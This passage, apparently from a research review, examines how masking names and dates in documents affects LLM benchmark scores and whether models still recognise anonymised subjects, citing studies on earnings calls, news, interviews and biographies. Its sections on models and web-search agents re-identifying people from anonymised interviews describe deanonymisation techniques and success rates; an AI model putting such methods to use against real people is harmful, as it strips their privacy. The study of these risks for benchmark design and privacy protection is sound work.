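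Removing the figures loses information because they are useful to any reader. It is less clear what the model got from the names. They may have helped it keep track of who was speaking about what, or recall what it had learned about the company before the call, such as whether the company usually has plenty of cash. An analyst can legitimately use such knowledge in a forecast, so the study counts its removal as a loss.

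### Lost evidence and changed readings

Anonymising a text can mislead a model by making it miss a passage it would have relied on, or by making it interpret that passage differently. To separate these effects, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rate each call on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity, competitive position and the risks of the countries where a company operates. The model had to support every rating with an exact quotation from the call.

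With spaCy's placeholders, the number of ratings with evidence fell by less than 4%, from 18,985 to 18,245. Some categories lost more. Evidence about country risk, for example, fell by 46%, as one would expect when country names are removed. The model also often quoted a different passage. For competitive position, it kept only 34% of the original quotations. Some of this switching might occur even if a model read the same call twice, since a long call usually contains several passages that could support the rating.

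When the model quoted the same passage from both versions, it generally assessed the anonymised one more negatively. With spaCy's placeholders, its estimates of downgrade risk rose by about three to four percentage points for several financial factors, including cash flow and liquidity. A manager's remark that debt has risen to AMOUNT-3 may sound more worrying than the same remark with a modest figure.

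The researchers then divided the loss of predictive power between the two causes. They built four versions of each call's overall rating. One used the original evidence and the original interpretation, and one used the anonymised version of both. Between these were a "swapped" version, with new evidence wherever the passage had changed but the original reading of shared passages, and a "reread" version, with the original evidence but the anonymised reading of shared passages. If *F* is the share of the variation in downgrades that a version explains, after an adjustment for the number of variables, then

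lost evidence = ½ × [(*F* original − *F* swapped) + (*F* reread − *F* anonymised)]

changed reading = ½ × [(*F* original − *F* reread) + (*F* swapped − *F* anonymised)]

Each formula averages the loss from a cause when it comes first and when it comes second, because the order can affect the result. The two parts always add up to the total loss. With either method, changed readings accounted for 59% of the total and lost evidence for 41%.

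The split is uncertain because the formulas divide a total loss of only about 0.008 in the main analysis, where *F* fell from 0.226 to 0.218. It also depends on a rule for deciding when two quotations are the same passage. Still, the analysis found that many errors begin with the right passage, so checking whether the evidence survived anonymisation won't catch all of the damage.

The researchers also propose a way to spot damaged documents without waiting for the outcome. For each document they calculate

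gap = |*A*/*ρ* − *R*|

which measures how far the anonymised score strays from the original after allowing for its general faintness. If the straying is symmetrical and unrelated to the original score, the slope for documents with a gap of *g* should be *β* ÷ [*ρ*(1 + *g*²)]. A document with a gap of 1 would then carry half the signal of one with no gap. The data agreed with the direction of this prediction. With spaCy's placeholders, the anonymised score's slope was about 37% smaller for each additional standard deviation of the gap.

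### What an extraction benchmark can borrow

The most useful idea is to measure information loss where recall can't help, and subtract it. An extraction benchmark could do this with biographies of people the model has never heard of. Anonymising them blocks no memories of the subject, so any fall in score comes from damage to the text or to the model's ability to follow it. If the texts are otherwise alike,

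fall due to familiarity = fall for famous people − fall for unknown people

In the invented benchmark used earlier, placeholders lowered the score on 40 biographies of famous people from 92% to 81%. Suppose the builder adds 40 biographies of unknown people, and placeholders lower the score on those from 88% to 80%. Then 8 points of the original 11-point fall would be attributed to damage that placeholders do even when the person is unknown, and the remaining 3 to the model's familiarity with the famous people.

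Forty biographies are far too few to measure those 3 points. If each fall has a standard error of about 3.1 points, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference is 4.4. Reducing it to 1.5 would take roughly 340 biographies in each group. The groups also have to be comparable, which is difficult because biographies of famous people mention more famous places, prizes and colleagues. A placeholder for the Nobel Prize removes more information than one for a village sports award. If the builder can't match the groups on how much information the placeholders remove, some of the remaining 3 points would still be information loss.

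Restoring one type of detail at a time is easier to copy. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of analysts' reports on companies, uses a similar approach. It hides the company's name and the analyst's target price (a forecast of the share price) but keeps other forecasts and the analyst's arguments. The researchers also score the reports with only the name hidden, with only the target price hidden, and with neither hidden. A builder could likewise hide a person's name and keep the dates, then do the reverse. If accuracy on employers falls only when the dates are hidden, the model was probably using the dates to work out which job came last rather than remembering the person.

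Asking the model for a quotation with each answer would also let a reader check whether the passage still supports the gold label after anonymisation, and remove the field from the comparison if it doesn't. On the original text, an answer whose quotation doesn't state the fact may come from a name-based shortcut. A quotation that does state the fact is weaker evidence against a shortcut, since a model can recall the answer and then find a matching sentence.

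### What doesn't carry over from forecasting

The finance tests rely on an answer that appears in neither the document nor the training data. In extraction, by contrast, the gold label should be in the text, and if the subject is famous, the model has probably memorised the answer too. Using a new document rules out memorisation only for new facts, not for something like a date of birth.

Forecasting also differs from extraction in that the model may use what it already knows about a company. So part of what the credit-rating study calls information loss is what the builder of an extraction benchmark would want to remove. The 5.8-point slope with only names visible doesn't show how much of the benefit would count as legitimate reading.

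A builder also cannot assume that the original text always gives the better answer, which the equation *A* = *ρR* + *u* implies when *u* is pure noise. Wang and Song's name masking eliminated GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels and raised its accuracy on gender to 100%. For those fields, the anonymised answers were correct where the originals were wrong, so an analysis that treated the originals as the standard would have counted these corrections as damage from anonymisation.

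Finally, a placeholder can become the answer itself. If the task is to fill in an employer field, the correct answer after anonymisation is "ORGANISATION-2" instead of "Boeing". A model can copy the right marker without knowing anything about the organisation, so a correct answer is good evidence of reading. Copying the marker is also a slightly different task from returning "Boeing", because the marker already shows which words in the text name an organisation and where they begin and end. For fields like this, some of the change in score therefore comes from the new form of the answer. The finance studies can't be used to estimate this effect, because a forecast is a number between 0 and 1 whether or not the company is named.

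## Whether models can still recognise an anonymised subject

Anonymisation can also fail in the opposite way, when the score holds steady because the model can still recognise the subject. If a model infers that PERSON-1 is Sheryl Crow, it can recall her date of birth as easily as if the text named her. A steady score on anonymised texts is therefore good evidence of careful reading only if the model couldn't recognise the people in them.

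### How a few details identify a person

Suppose an anonymised encyclopedia entry says, "PERSON-1 grew up in Skarnholm, trained as a nurse and won a national fiction prize in 1994." The encyclopedia has 2 million biographies, of which 200 are about people from Skarnholm and 60 are about people who won a national fiction prize that year. Neither detail alone identifies the subject, but the two together almost certainly do if prizes and home towns are unrelated. One biography in 10,000 is about someone from Skarnholm, so the chance that any of the other 59 winners also came from there is about 0.6%. If the sentence had named the prize, the year might have been enough, because many prizes have a single winner each year.

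Privacy researchers call such details indirect identifiers. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, cite a finding from 2000 that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender singles out 87% of Americans. They ran 12 anonymisation tools on synthetic texts about people with realistic US census details. They counted a person as re-identified if another model could infer either a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough indirect identifiers to reduce the estimated number of matching people to fewer than five. The re-identification rate was 44% when the texts gave details in a standard form and 69% when they gave them in unusual forms.

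Someone who has narrowed an anonymised subject down to a few ordinary Americans still needs a list of the population to find a name. Wikipedia is effectively that list for famous people, and language models have trained on it.

### Company documents without company names

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, took the chief executive's opening statement from earnings calls held between 2006 and September 2023, all before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. They hid the names, figures, places and dates, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, year and quarter. From one statement, it correctly identified Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. The paper describes the wording as generic, but some clues remained. The statement mentioned "design centers", which is what this furniture company calls its shops, and a change in tax law, which fits early 2018, just after a large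 US tax cut.

*The Memorization Problem* gives these results by company size:

| Company size | Calls | Company correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 593 | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| Medium | 586 | 40.8% | 39.9% |
| Small | 466 | 30.9% | 33.3% |

GPT-4o recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It also gave the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls, but for only 2.0% of Meta's and 1.4% of Microsoft's. The last two figures are suspiciously low, because the model had the right year for 73% of Meta's calls and 62% of Microsoft's, and choosing quarters at random would have produced about 18% and 15%. The model and the dataset may have labelled quarters differently, for example by the date of the call instead of the period it discussed.

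Engelberg and colleagues had reduced recognition to chance on news articles with the method that Lopez-Lira and colleagues adopted. The amount of text may explain the difference in results, since an executive's statement covers a whole quarter while an article usually reports one event. GPT-4o's results on masked headlines fit this explanation. It named 55.6% of companies in the largest tenth by market value when given at least ten headlines about each from the same month, but only 7.5% when given single headlines.

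Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model's score of 7.5% is more than five times the 1.4% expected from random guessing. However, their results also show that always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so for the largest companies the model did barely better than a guess that ignored the headline.

A model can recognise the subject of a document it has never seen. Given monthly groups of headlines, GPT-4o named the company in 21.1% of cases from its training period and 28.6% of the 133 cases from after it. The mix of companies may have differed, but the model can't have memorised the later headlines, so it must have recognised the businesses they described. Similarly, in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), the credit-rating study discussed in the previous section, GPT-4o mini identified 66.9% of the companies in calls that spaCy had masked,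 although the study's main sample of calls took place after the model's cutoff. It could date only 6.0% of the calls. Models are therefore likely to recognise many of the subjects in newly written biographies of famous people.

### A choice of four companies

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose between given answers instead of writing text. They masked news about large US companies, replacing names with "the company" and dates with words such as "recently". They kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share because these are often the news itself. For each of 400 items, a model had to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector.

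Commercial models picked the right company from four options 62–74% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%, and favouring companies that are often in the news would score 28%. The second strategy would have scored 36% if the researchers had drawn the three wrong answers at random, because the right company always had news on the day in question. To reduce this advantage, they chose wrong answers with similar amounts of news to the right one.

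These rates overstate how often the models recognised a company, because some correct answers were lucky. If a model recognises a share *r* of the companies and is right 28% of the time on the rest, then

accuracy = *r* + 0.28 × (1 − *r*)

By this estimate, the commercial models recognised between 47% and 64% of the companies. Laya, an open model, was right 32% of the time, which implies it recognised about 6% of them. With 400 items, it could also have scored 32% without recognising any.

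### Why prices reveal less than words

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, found far less recognition in a trading benchmark based on 300 large Chinese companies. Their masked data contained share prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news. They gave ten models 200 samples and asked for the company and the date. The best model put the right company first in 3.0% of cases and among its five guesses in 10.2%. No model both included the right company in its five guesses and came within seven trading days of the date in more than 1.5% of cases.

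Zhu and colleagues regard these rates as close to chance. But a random list of five from the 300 companies would include the right one only 1.7% of the time, so the best model got some information from the data, though it failed to identify most companies.

A price history contains no products, places or events that would link it to a company, and many share prices rise and fall together. Models have memorised some prices, but mainly as facts they can retrieve when given a name and a date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given both, stated the closing prices of the largest companies from 2014 to September 2023 with an average error of 3.2%. Identifying the company and date from the prices seems to be much harder. A low recognition rate on masked prices is therefore not evidence that models would fail to recognise masked biographies, which consist largely of distinctive events.

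Zhu and colleagues also found that names could change a model's reasoning without changing its results much. When company codes were visible, one model called a share a "defensive blue-chip", although its data contained only prices. When the codes were hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. In a fuller test where a model could look up market data, its median return was −2.1% with names and dates visible and −1.8% with both hidden.

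### Interviews and web search

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, studied whether people can be re-identified from interviews. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A language model used those public details to write a synthetic interview with each person, and reviewers removed the names. Because the researchers knew who each interview was about, they could score the identifications reliably.

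Three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the people from memory alone. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and weaker model, identified 2.8%. With web search, the five best configurations reached 47.0–48.3%. But in about half of their successes, two leading models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, had come up with the right name before it appeared in any search result. When Wen and Li repeated those cases without search, the models still got about 80% right.

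They then tested further masking on 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. Twelve configurations, most of them with web search, identified the following shares on average:

| Change to the interview | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% |
| Software masks remaining names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Software masks them and a model paraphrases the text | 45.9% |
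| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34.2% |

The false details most closely resemble entity substitution. Several models noticed the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and named the right person. At least one configuration still identified 99 of the 143 people. If a biography is rewritten with a new birthplace and employer but enough of the original survives, a model may likewise recognise the subject and take the changes for mistakes.

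Wen and Li also report that at least one model identified the subject in 85.3% of interviews after software masking. The best single model, Kimi K3, had exactly the same score. Either the other 11 configurations identified nobody that Kimi K3 missed, which would be surprising, or the figure is Kimi K3's own score. The figure also doesn't apply to interviews in general, because the best models had identified about 97% of this selected sample before the extra masking, compared with about 48% of the full set.

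Identification rates for real interviews depend heavily on who is speaking. Wen and Li found verified matches for 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic published about people's use of AI at work. They cite two earlier studies of scientists from the same set, which matched 6 of 24 and 9 of 33. Scientists are easier to identify because they describe projects that also appear in published papers.

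Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested anonymisation on 53 of these real interviews, all of which a search-enabled model had already matched to a person. After standard masking, three models identified 26, 27 and 40 of the speakers. A more thorough method, which finds and rewrites identifying details in each interview, reduced these counts to between 0 and 7.

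The thorough method gave more protection than standard masking but kept less of the information that Li and colleagues wanted to preserve for research (72–76%, compared with 95.6%). Another method, which replaces words at random, prevented every identification at its strictest setting but kept none of the information. Benchmark builders face the same trade-off, because stronger anonymisation makes models less likely to recognise the subject but is more likely to remove information.

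### Why public sources are the hard case

An anonymised Wikipedia biography is a lightly edited copy of a page on which the model has probably trained. It keeps most of the wording and the order of events, and the same facts appear in obituaries, profiles and other articles. Models can recognise novels from short passages with no names, and a biography contains much more identifying information. A private interview has no published original, so a model has to connect scattered details to identify the person.

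Models that can search the web during a benchmark may also find the original page. In Wen and Li's tests, models named the right person in 91.2% of cases where that person appeared in the search results. A check without search would therefore underestimate recognition in such a benchmark.

Stronger rewriting is less useful for extraction benchmarks than for privacy, because the facts that identify a person, such as an award, employer or birthplace, are often the ones the model has to extract. Removing them leaves nothing to extract, and making them vague changes the task. Benchmark builders can replace them with invented facts and change the gold labels to match, but the test then measures performance on a different text.

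### Names that the software misses

This assumes the software has found the names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) built AmBench to test that step in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* It contains more than 12,000 real but unusual names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as Albanir (Albania) or Versache (Versace). Each name appears in two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing.

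The best of 12 models, GPT-5-mini, detected 82% of these names on average, compared with 99.6% of common American first names. GPT-5 detected 62% of them, but only 12% of those that resemble minerals. Many models found a name in one text but missed the same name in another.

Pham and colleagues chose difficult names and texts, so these aren't typical error rates. Volunteers also struggled, classing 66% of names as human in a survey that focused on those the models often got wrong. Some errors are harmless for anonymisation. If the software mistakes a person for a company, it will probably still hide the name, although the placeholder will be wrong. But if it doesn't list the name at all, the name stays in the text.

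Famous subjects' names are usually easy to detect, so the greater risk is the unusual names of relatives, bands or villages, any of which could reveal the subject. Missed names could also distort the comparison between famous and unknown people that the previous section proposed for measuring information loss. If the software leaves more names in the biographies of unknown people, those texts lose less information and their scores fall less. The builder would then overestimate how much of the fall in famous people's scores came from familiarity.

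### Hiding dates as well as names

Replacing "Sheryl Crow" with PERSON-1 in a biography hides very little if the text keeps "11 February 1962". *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes dates as well as names. It turns five real news stories, including the US dispute over TikTok, into timelines and asks models to predict what happens next. Within each story, it shifts every date by the same random number of days, up to 180 in either direction. This preserves the gaps between events, and a model gains nothing by answering with the real dates.

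The researchers then tested whether three other models could recognise each story. They revised timelines that still contained clues, and released a story only when none of the three could name the specific event.

This method would need changes for biographies. A shift of 180 days moves a birth year by one at most, and it preserves the gaps between a person's birth, first job and major award, which can be distinctive. A shift of 15 years would hide more, but it could place the person's military service or Olympic medal in a year with no such war or Games. The rules in Tighidet and colleagues' *MemoReason* deal with some of these problems by changing the gaps too.

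When Wang, Bian and colleagues restored the real names and dates, scores on their yes-or-no questions rose by an average of only 1.0 point out of 100. They conclude that these predictions don't depend on memorised identities. The same result could occur if the tested models had already recognised the stories under their false names, since restoring the real ones would then add no information. The recognition check makes this less likely, but only if the three checking models were about as capable as the tested models.

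### What a recognition check needs

The simplest check is to give a model the anonymised text and ask whom it describes. The builder has to compare the model's answer with the true name, because models sometimes claim to recognise people who don't exist, as Wang and Song found.

The result also needs to be compared with a chance baseline that accounts for informed guessing. In a benchmark of musicians, a model might do fairly well by always naming the most famous one who fits the genre. Offering a choice of names makes the baseline easier to calculate, as long as the wrong names fit the visible facts about as well as the right one. If three of the four candidates were born in the wrong century, a model can find the answer by elimination.

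Small samples limit what the check can show. With 40 biographies and four equally plausible names for each, a model that guesses would get about 10 right, and a score of 16 or more would be unlikely to happen by chance. If a model has no list of names to choose from and identifies none of the 40 people, its true recognition rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The models used to check anonymisation should include the model being tested, and any others should be at least as strong. After software masking, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 27% of Wen and Li's selected interviews, while Kimi K3 identified 85%. A benchmark builder who checked only with GPT-4.1 Mini would have greatly overestimated the protection. Settings also matter, since GPT-5 Mini identified 49% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at high effort.

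Refusals should be counted separately from failures to identify the subject, because a model that declines to name someone may still recognise them and use that information in another task. Wen and Li found that GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning effort, identified 95% of the people in the selected sample before the extra masking. When the prompt told it to protect privacy, it named none of them.

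Even a well-designed check can't prove that a text is anonymous. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that a failed attempt to identify the subject shows only that one prompt didn't work, and another might. A builder also has to repeat the check for each new model, because it may recognise a subject that earlier models couldn't. Li and colleagues make the same point about privacy and recommend testing a text with several models before releasing it.

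### Recognition is not recall

A model that recognises a subject may still take its answer from the text. GPT-5.6 Luna recognised nearly all of Wang and Song's public figures, but it usually declined to fill in an occupation that the text didn't give. A model may also recognise someone without remembering the fact needed to fill in the form.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues go too far when they treat successful identification as proof that later knowledge affects the model's answer. Identification shows only that the model could use such knowledge. They accept elsewhere that knowledge of later events usually makes no difference when a model extracts names and objective figures. It matters more for questions that require judgement, such as which risks a company faced in 2007, because a model that knows about the 2008 financial crisis may choose different ones. On a biographical form, later knowledge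 is more likely to affect "main achievement" than "date of birth".

Dehkordi and colleagues looked for signs that recognising a company had helped their commercial models judge whether news would raise or lower its share price. One model's judgements had a correlation of 0.026 with the day's price moves when names were hidden and 0.029 when they were visible. This is weak evidence that memory did not help, because the model picked the right company in 74% of masked cases, so seeing the names may have added little.

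Laya, which barely recognised the companies, provides better evidence. Its judgements matched price moves before the market opened but not those afterwards, as the commercial models' did, though the pattern was weaker. The pattern therefore doesn't require recognition, although recognition could still have strengthened it in the commercial models. Dehkordi and colleagues say that none of their comparisons directly tests memorisation.

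An extraction benchmark could compare a model's accuracy on subjects it recognised with its accuracy on subjects it didn't. Higher accuracy on the recognised subjects could come from recall, but the texts that reveal a subject's identity also tend to be the most detailed, which could make their facts easier to extract.

A more direct test would delete one fact, such as the date of birth, from an anonymised biography. If the model still supplies the date, and nothing in the text implies it, the model must have recognised the person and recalled it. Wang and Song's name masking stopped Luna from filling in missing facts, but their texts were too short to identify anyone without a name. Full biographies could give a different result.

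## Checks that leave the names in place

Hiding or replacing names can remove useful information, make a text confusing or leave its subject recognisable. Researchers can avoid these problems by using checks that leave the names in place. They can withhold the document, compare famous subjects with obscure ones, or use documents that the model can't have seen. They can also search the training data for the text, or train a model that never learns the names.

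### Asking without the document

The easiest check is to ask the same questions without the document. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, tried this on TriviaQA questions with passages from Wikipedia. The models' scores barely fell, and some rose slightly.

Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. MIMEO is a tool that compiles a person's public writing and talks into a file for an AI agent. Kassis wrote 40 questions about statements by four well-known computer scientists, including Andrej Karpathy. Half were about statements repeated in many places, and half were about statements found in a single source. Nearly all the single-source questions asked for a particular phrase. The table gives the results for those questions.

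| What the model received with the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| A one-line instruction naming the expert | 5 |
| A profile that another model wrote from memory | 9 |
| Passages found by keyword search | 17 |
| The MIMEO file | 20 |

The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Kassis took the questions from the material used to build the files. The first three rows are more informative. Without sources, the model answered at most half of these questions, whichever of four graders marked them, but nearly all of those about widely repeated statements. A model's recall about a famous person therefore depends heavily on which fact is asked for. Most fields on a biographical form, such as occupation or birthplace, are closer to the widely repeated statements.

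The prompt also affects how readily a model guesses. Claude gave no wrong answers to the single-source questions when the prompt contained only the question. With the one-line instruction or the profile written from memory, it gave one to four wrong answers, depending on the grader.

A high score without the document shows that a model could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when it had the document. A low score doesn't rule out recall either. Calderon and colleagues found that the document can prompt a memory that the question alone doesn't.

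A benchmark builder can learn more by scoring the fields the model gets right without the documents separately from the rest. In the invented benchmark used earlier, the model filled in 368 of 400 fields correctly. Suppose it gets 250 fields right without the biographies. With them, it gets 245 of those 250 right (98%) and 123 of the other 150 (82%). The 82% is better evidence of reading than the overall 92%, because the model couldn't answer those 150 fields from the name alone. But the gap between 98% and 82% doesn't measure how much memory helped, since obscure facts may also be harder to find in the text.

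### Famous and obscure subjects

If a model relies on memory, it should do better on documents about famous people than about obscure ones. But documents about famous people also tend to be longer and clearer. A singer's Wikipedia article usually gives her date of birth beside her name and her occupation in the first sentence. An article about a village councillor may be three sentences long and leave the reader to work out when he held office. A model that remembered nothing about either person could still do better on the singer. Length can also bias the comparison the other way, because a longer article contains more names and dates that the model could confuse.

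Kassis repeated the single-source test with three less famous researchers. Claude declined to identify them in 30–90% of attempts, compared with 0–10% for the original four. It answered 6 of 18 questions about the three new researchers with no sources and 17 with the MIMEO files.

Kassis had expected the files to help more with less famous people, since the model would have less to recall. The files beat the profiles written from memory by 61 points for the less famous group and 55 for the famous one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −20 to +33 points, which is too wide to tell whether fame matters. Kassis screened the source material for quantity and quality, but didn't match the two groups on the length or clarity of their documents.

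Matching documents on length and on how plainly they state each fact would help, although famous people with short, vague articles may be unusual in other ways. Comparing well-known and little-known facts within the same biography would keep the person and the document constant, but the best-known facts are often also the most prominent in the text. Wang and Song avoided the problem by putting famous and unknown names into identical texts, but those texts were very artificial.

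### Documents newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a document written after its knowledge cutoff, but the published cutoff is only a rough guide. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024 without giving it any articles. Its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. This doesn't matter if a researcher uses only documents from after the stated date, but in a comparison of earlier and later documents, the researcher would treat several months of largely unfamiliar news as memorised.

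In finance, knowledge of later outcomes is the main worry. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a revised version of the paper on Kodak and other companies discussed earlier, explain their test for it in full. When they give the model only a company and a date and ask which way the share price went, it may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Its recall score is the probability that it gives one of the first two:

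recall score = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

They then ask the model to judge a headline from the previous day as good, neutral or bad news for the company. They describe this judgement as

judgement = what the text supports + *γ* × *L* × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the text. *L* is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, estimated by the recall score, and *γ* is how much that memory affects the judgement. If *γ* is zero, the memorised outcome has no effect on the judgement. If *γ* is positive, judgements should predict returns better when the recall score is high.

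Llama 3.3 70B had a December 2023 cutoff. Its recall score was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, and the model was almost certain to answer "unknown" for about 42%. For dates in 2024, no score exceeded 0.0001. Before the cutoff, each step up in the judgement (from bad to neutral, or neutral to good) went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was zero and 0.30 points higher when it was one.

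Gao and colleagues take this difference as a sign that memory affected the judgements. The difference could also arise because models remember dramatic days best, when share prices react more strongly to news. The analysis adjusts for each company's and each day's average return, but not for how strongly prices react to news.

The difference was no longer statistically significant after the cutoff, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because recall scores in 2024 were so close to zero that there was almost no variation to test. Judgements also predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the earlier period. Comparing only the two periods would therefore have shown no sign of recall, which is a reason to be cautious about such comparisons. The earnings-call study discussed earlier also found better predictions of share prices after its model's cutoff.

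New documents help an extraction benchmark less than they help a forecasting test, because a model can still fill in old facts, such as a famous person's occupation, from the name. Wang and Song's texts were all newly written, but GPT-5.6 Luna still added remembered facts.

New documents are more useful for facts that have changed. If a famous executive has moved to another company since the cutoff, a model that answers from memory will give the old employer. The builder can count these errors just as they would count copied answers on an altered text, but without altering anything. But few fields on a biographical form change in any one year. A profile may also mention the old employer, so a model could give that answer after misreading the text.

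### Invented documents

A model can't have memorised the text or subject of a fully invented document, at least until the document leaks into training data. For *RepLiQA*, a contractor had 80–90 people write 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, such as news reports about imaginary people and places. Other workers wrote five questions about each document from an automatic summary, without seeing the full text. As a result, about 20% of the questions can't be answered from the documents, and the correct response to these is "unanswerable".

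To delay leaks, Monteiro and colleagues split the documents into five sets and published the first in June 2024. They scheduled the last for June 2025, so current models may have trained on the whole collection.

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and every one did better on TriviaQA than on *RepLiQA*. Cohere's Command R+ scored about half as much on *RepLiQA*'s invented documents as on TriviaQA, but for some models, such as Llama 3 8B, the gap was small. Without the documents, the models scored poorly on *RepLiQA*, as they should when the content is invented. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they receive.

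The comparison doesn't establish this, because, as with *CofCA*, the two sets of questions may not be equally hard. The scoring may also matter, because it counts how many words of the gold label appear in the model's answer, which favours long answers. This could help explain why GPT-3.5 beat the stronger GPT-4o on *RepLiQA*.

*NeoQA* uses language models to write the documents as well as the questions. GPT-4o produced 15 fictional timelines of ten events each and 1,800 news articles about them. After each event, Glockner and colleagues had the model propose several incompatible continuations and chose one at random, to keep it from retelling real events under new names. They also checked the invented names against Wikipedia. They removed the 42.5% of questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer from the sentences they were based on. In a sample of 350 items, the majority view of three human readers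 matched the gold label 94% of the time.

Some questions require the model to combine two facts. In one timeline, a blogger named Selvia Renek starts a scandal with an investigative article and later criticises a certification scheme. One question asks what the article's author criticised about the scheme. If the researchers remove every report that links Renek to the article, the model can no longer tell from the remaining texts who wrote it and should decline to answer.

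GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of such two-fact questions correctly when it had all the evidence, but when some was missing, it correctly declined to answer only 25% of the time. The open models also struggled, and when only the linking fact was missing, most of their errors were still giving the original answer. Models can therefore give answers the text doesn't support without remembering anything about the subject, so an unsupported answer about a famous person doesn't necessarily come from a name-based shortcut.

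A model can do well on questions about invented documents without seeing them. With four options and no articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 53.6% of the two-fact questions correctly, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about the time between events, it scored 24.4%. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaways in the questions. They suspect that a model can often pick out the correct answer because a similar model, GPT-4o, wrote the options. So a high score without the documents on a multiple-choice test may not even show that the model could have recalled the answers.

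The realism of invented documents is also hard to judge. Glockner and colleagues didn't measure how natural their articles sound, because no real articles about the same events exist for comparison. A real biography mentions wars, prizes and companies that an informed reader knows about, and using that knowledge is often legitimate. A good score on invented documents shows that a model can extract facts from such texts without memory, but not how much memory adds to its score on Wikipedia biographies.

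### Looking for the text in the training data

Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods assume that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. One popular method uses only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability, since a memorised passage should contain few very unlikely words.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of detecting whether a date falls within a model's training period. The tests used seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts about US shares on dates from 2019 to 2024. Success was measured by AUC, the probability that a model whose training period includes the date gets a higher score than one whose training period doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

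Adjusting for each model's usual scores reduced the AUC from 0.64–0.99 to 0.487–0.537. Before the adjustment, the methods had mostly been distinguishing between models. For a date in 2021, the correct answer includes the four newer models and excludes the three versions of GPT-2, which is much older. If the newer models assign higher probabilities to nearly all text, a method can give this answer without detecting any memorisation.

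Roy and colleagues also found a circular result in their own work. Their combined score included the time between the date and the model's cutoff, and they had used the same cutoff to decide the correct answers, so that component alone had an AUC of exactly 1. In the revised paper, they withdraw an earlier claim that filtering out suspect forecasts improved trading results.

Their near-chance results don't prove that the methods never work, because the models were small and the exact wording of a prompt dated before the cutoff may not have been in the training data. But the paper cites earlier studies that reached similar conclusions with other texts. In one, simple methods that never used the model beat the best membership tests on nine published datasets, because the texts from inside and outside the training data differed in obvious ways.

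Whether a text was in the training data is not always a clear question. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a text outside the training data may closely resemble one inside it. A lightly reworded training text may also keep the same information but no longer count as a match. Both cases are likely with biographies, which often repeat facts and phrases from one another.

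Even a reliable detector of training data would add little for a benchmark built from Wikipedia. Most of the older pages are probably in the training data of every large model. Detecting a page wouldn't show that the model can reproduce a particular fact from it, and the model could have learned that fact from another source even if the page was absent.

### Models trained without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed names from the training data as well as the test. They trained small models in pairs with the same design, settings and source texts. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text. The other, the "knowledgeless" model, trained on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with markers such as PERSON184, but left dates and numbers unchanged.

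Cohen and colleagues estimate from a hand check of 50 documents that the software that replaced names with markers missed 10–13% of mentions. They argue that most of these were rare names, from which the model would learn little. The software also gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different markers, and some descriptions identify a person without naming them.

After this training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on LAMA, a test of simple facts, and SQuAD, with and without a passage containing the answer.

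| Model and training data | Test | Ordinary, no passage | Knowledgeless, no passage | Ordinary, with passage | Knowledgeless, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 2.5 billion tokens | LAMA | 40.3% | 3.8% | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3B, 2.5 billion tokens | SQuAD | 39.7% | 1.9% | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| SmolLM 1.7B, 20 billion tokens | LAMA | 33.8% | 3.7% | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SmolLM 1.7B, 20 billion tokens | SQuAD | 27.5% | 1.9% | 49.8% | 56.7% |

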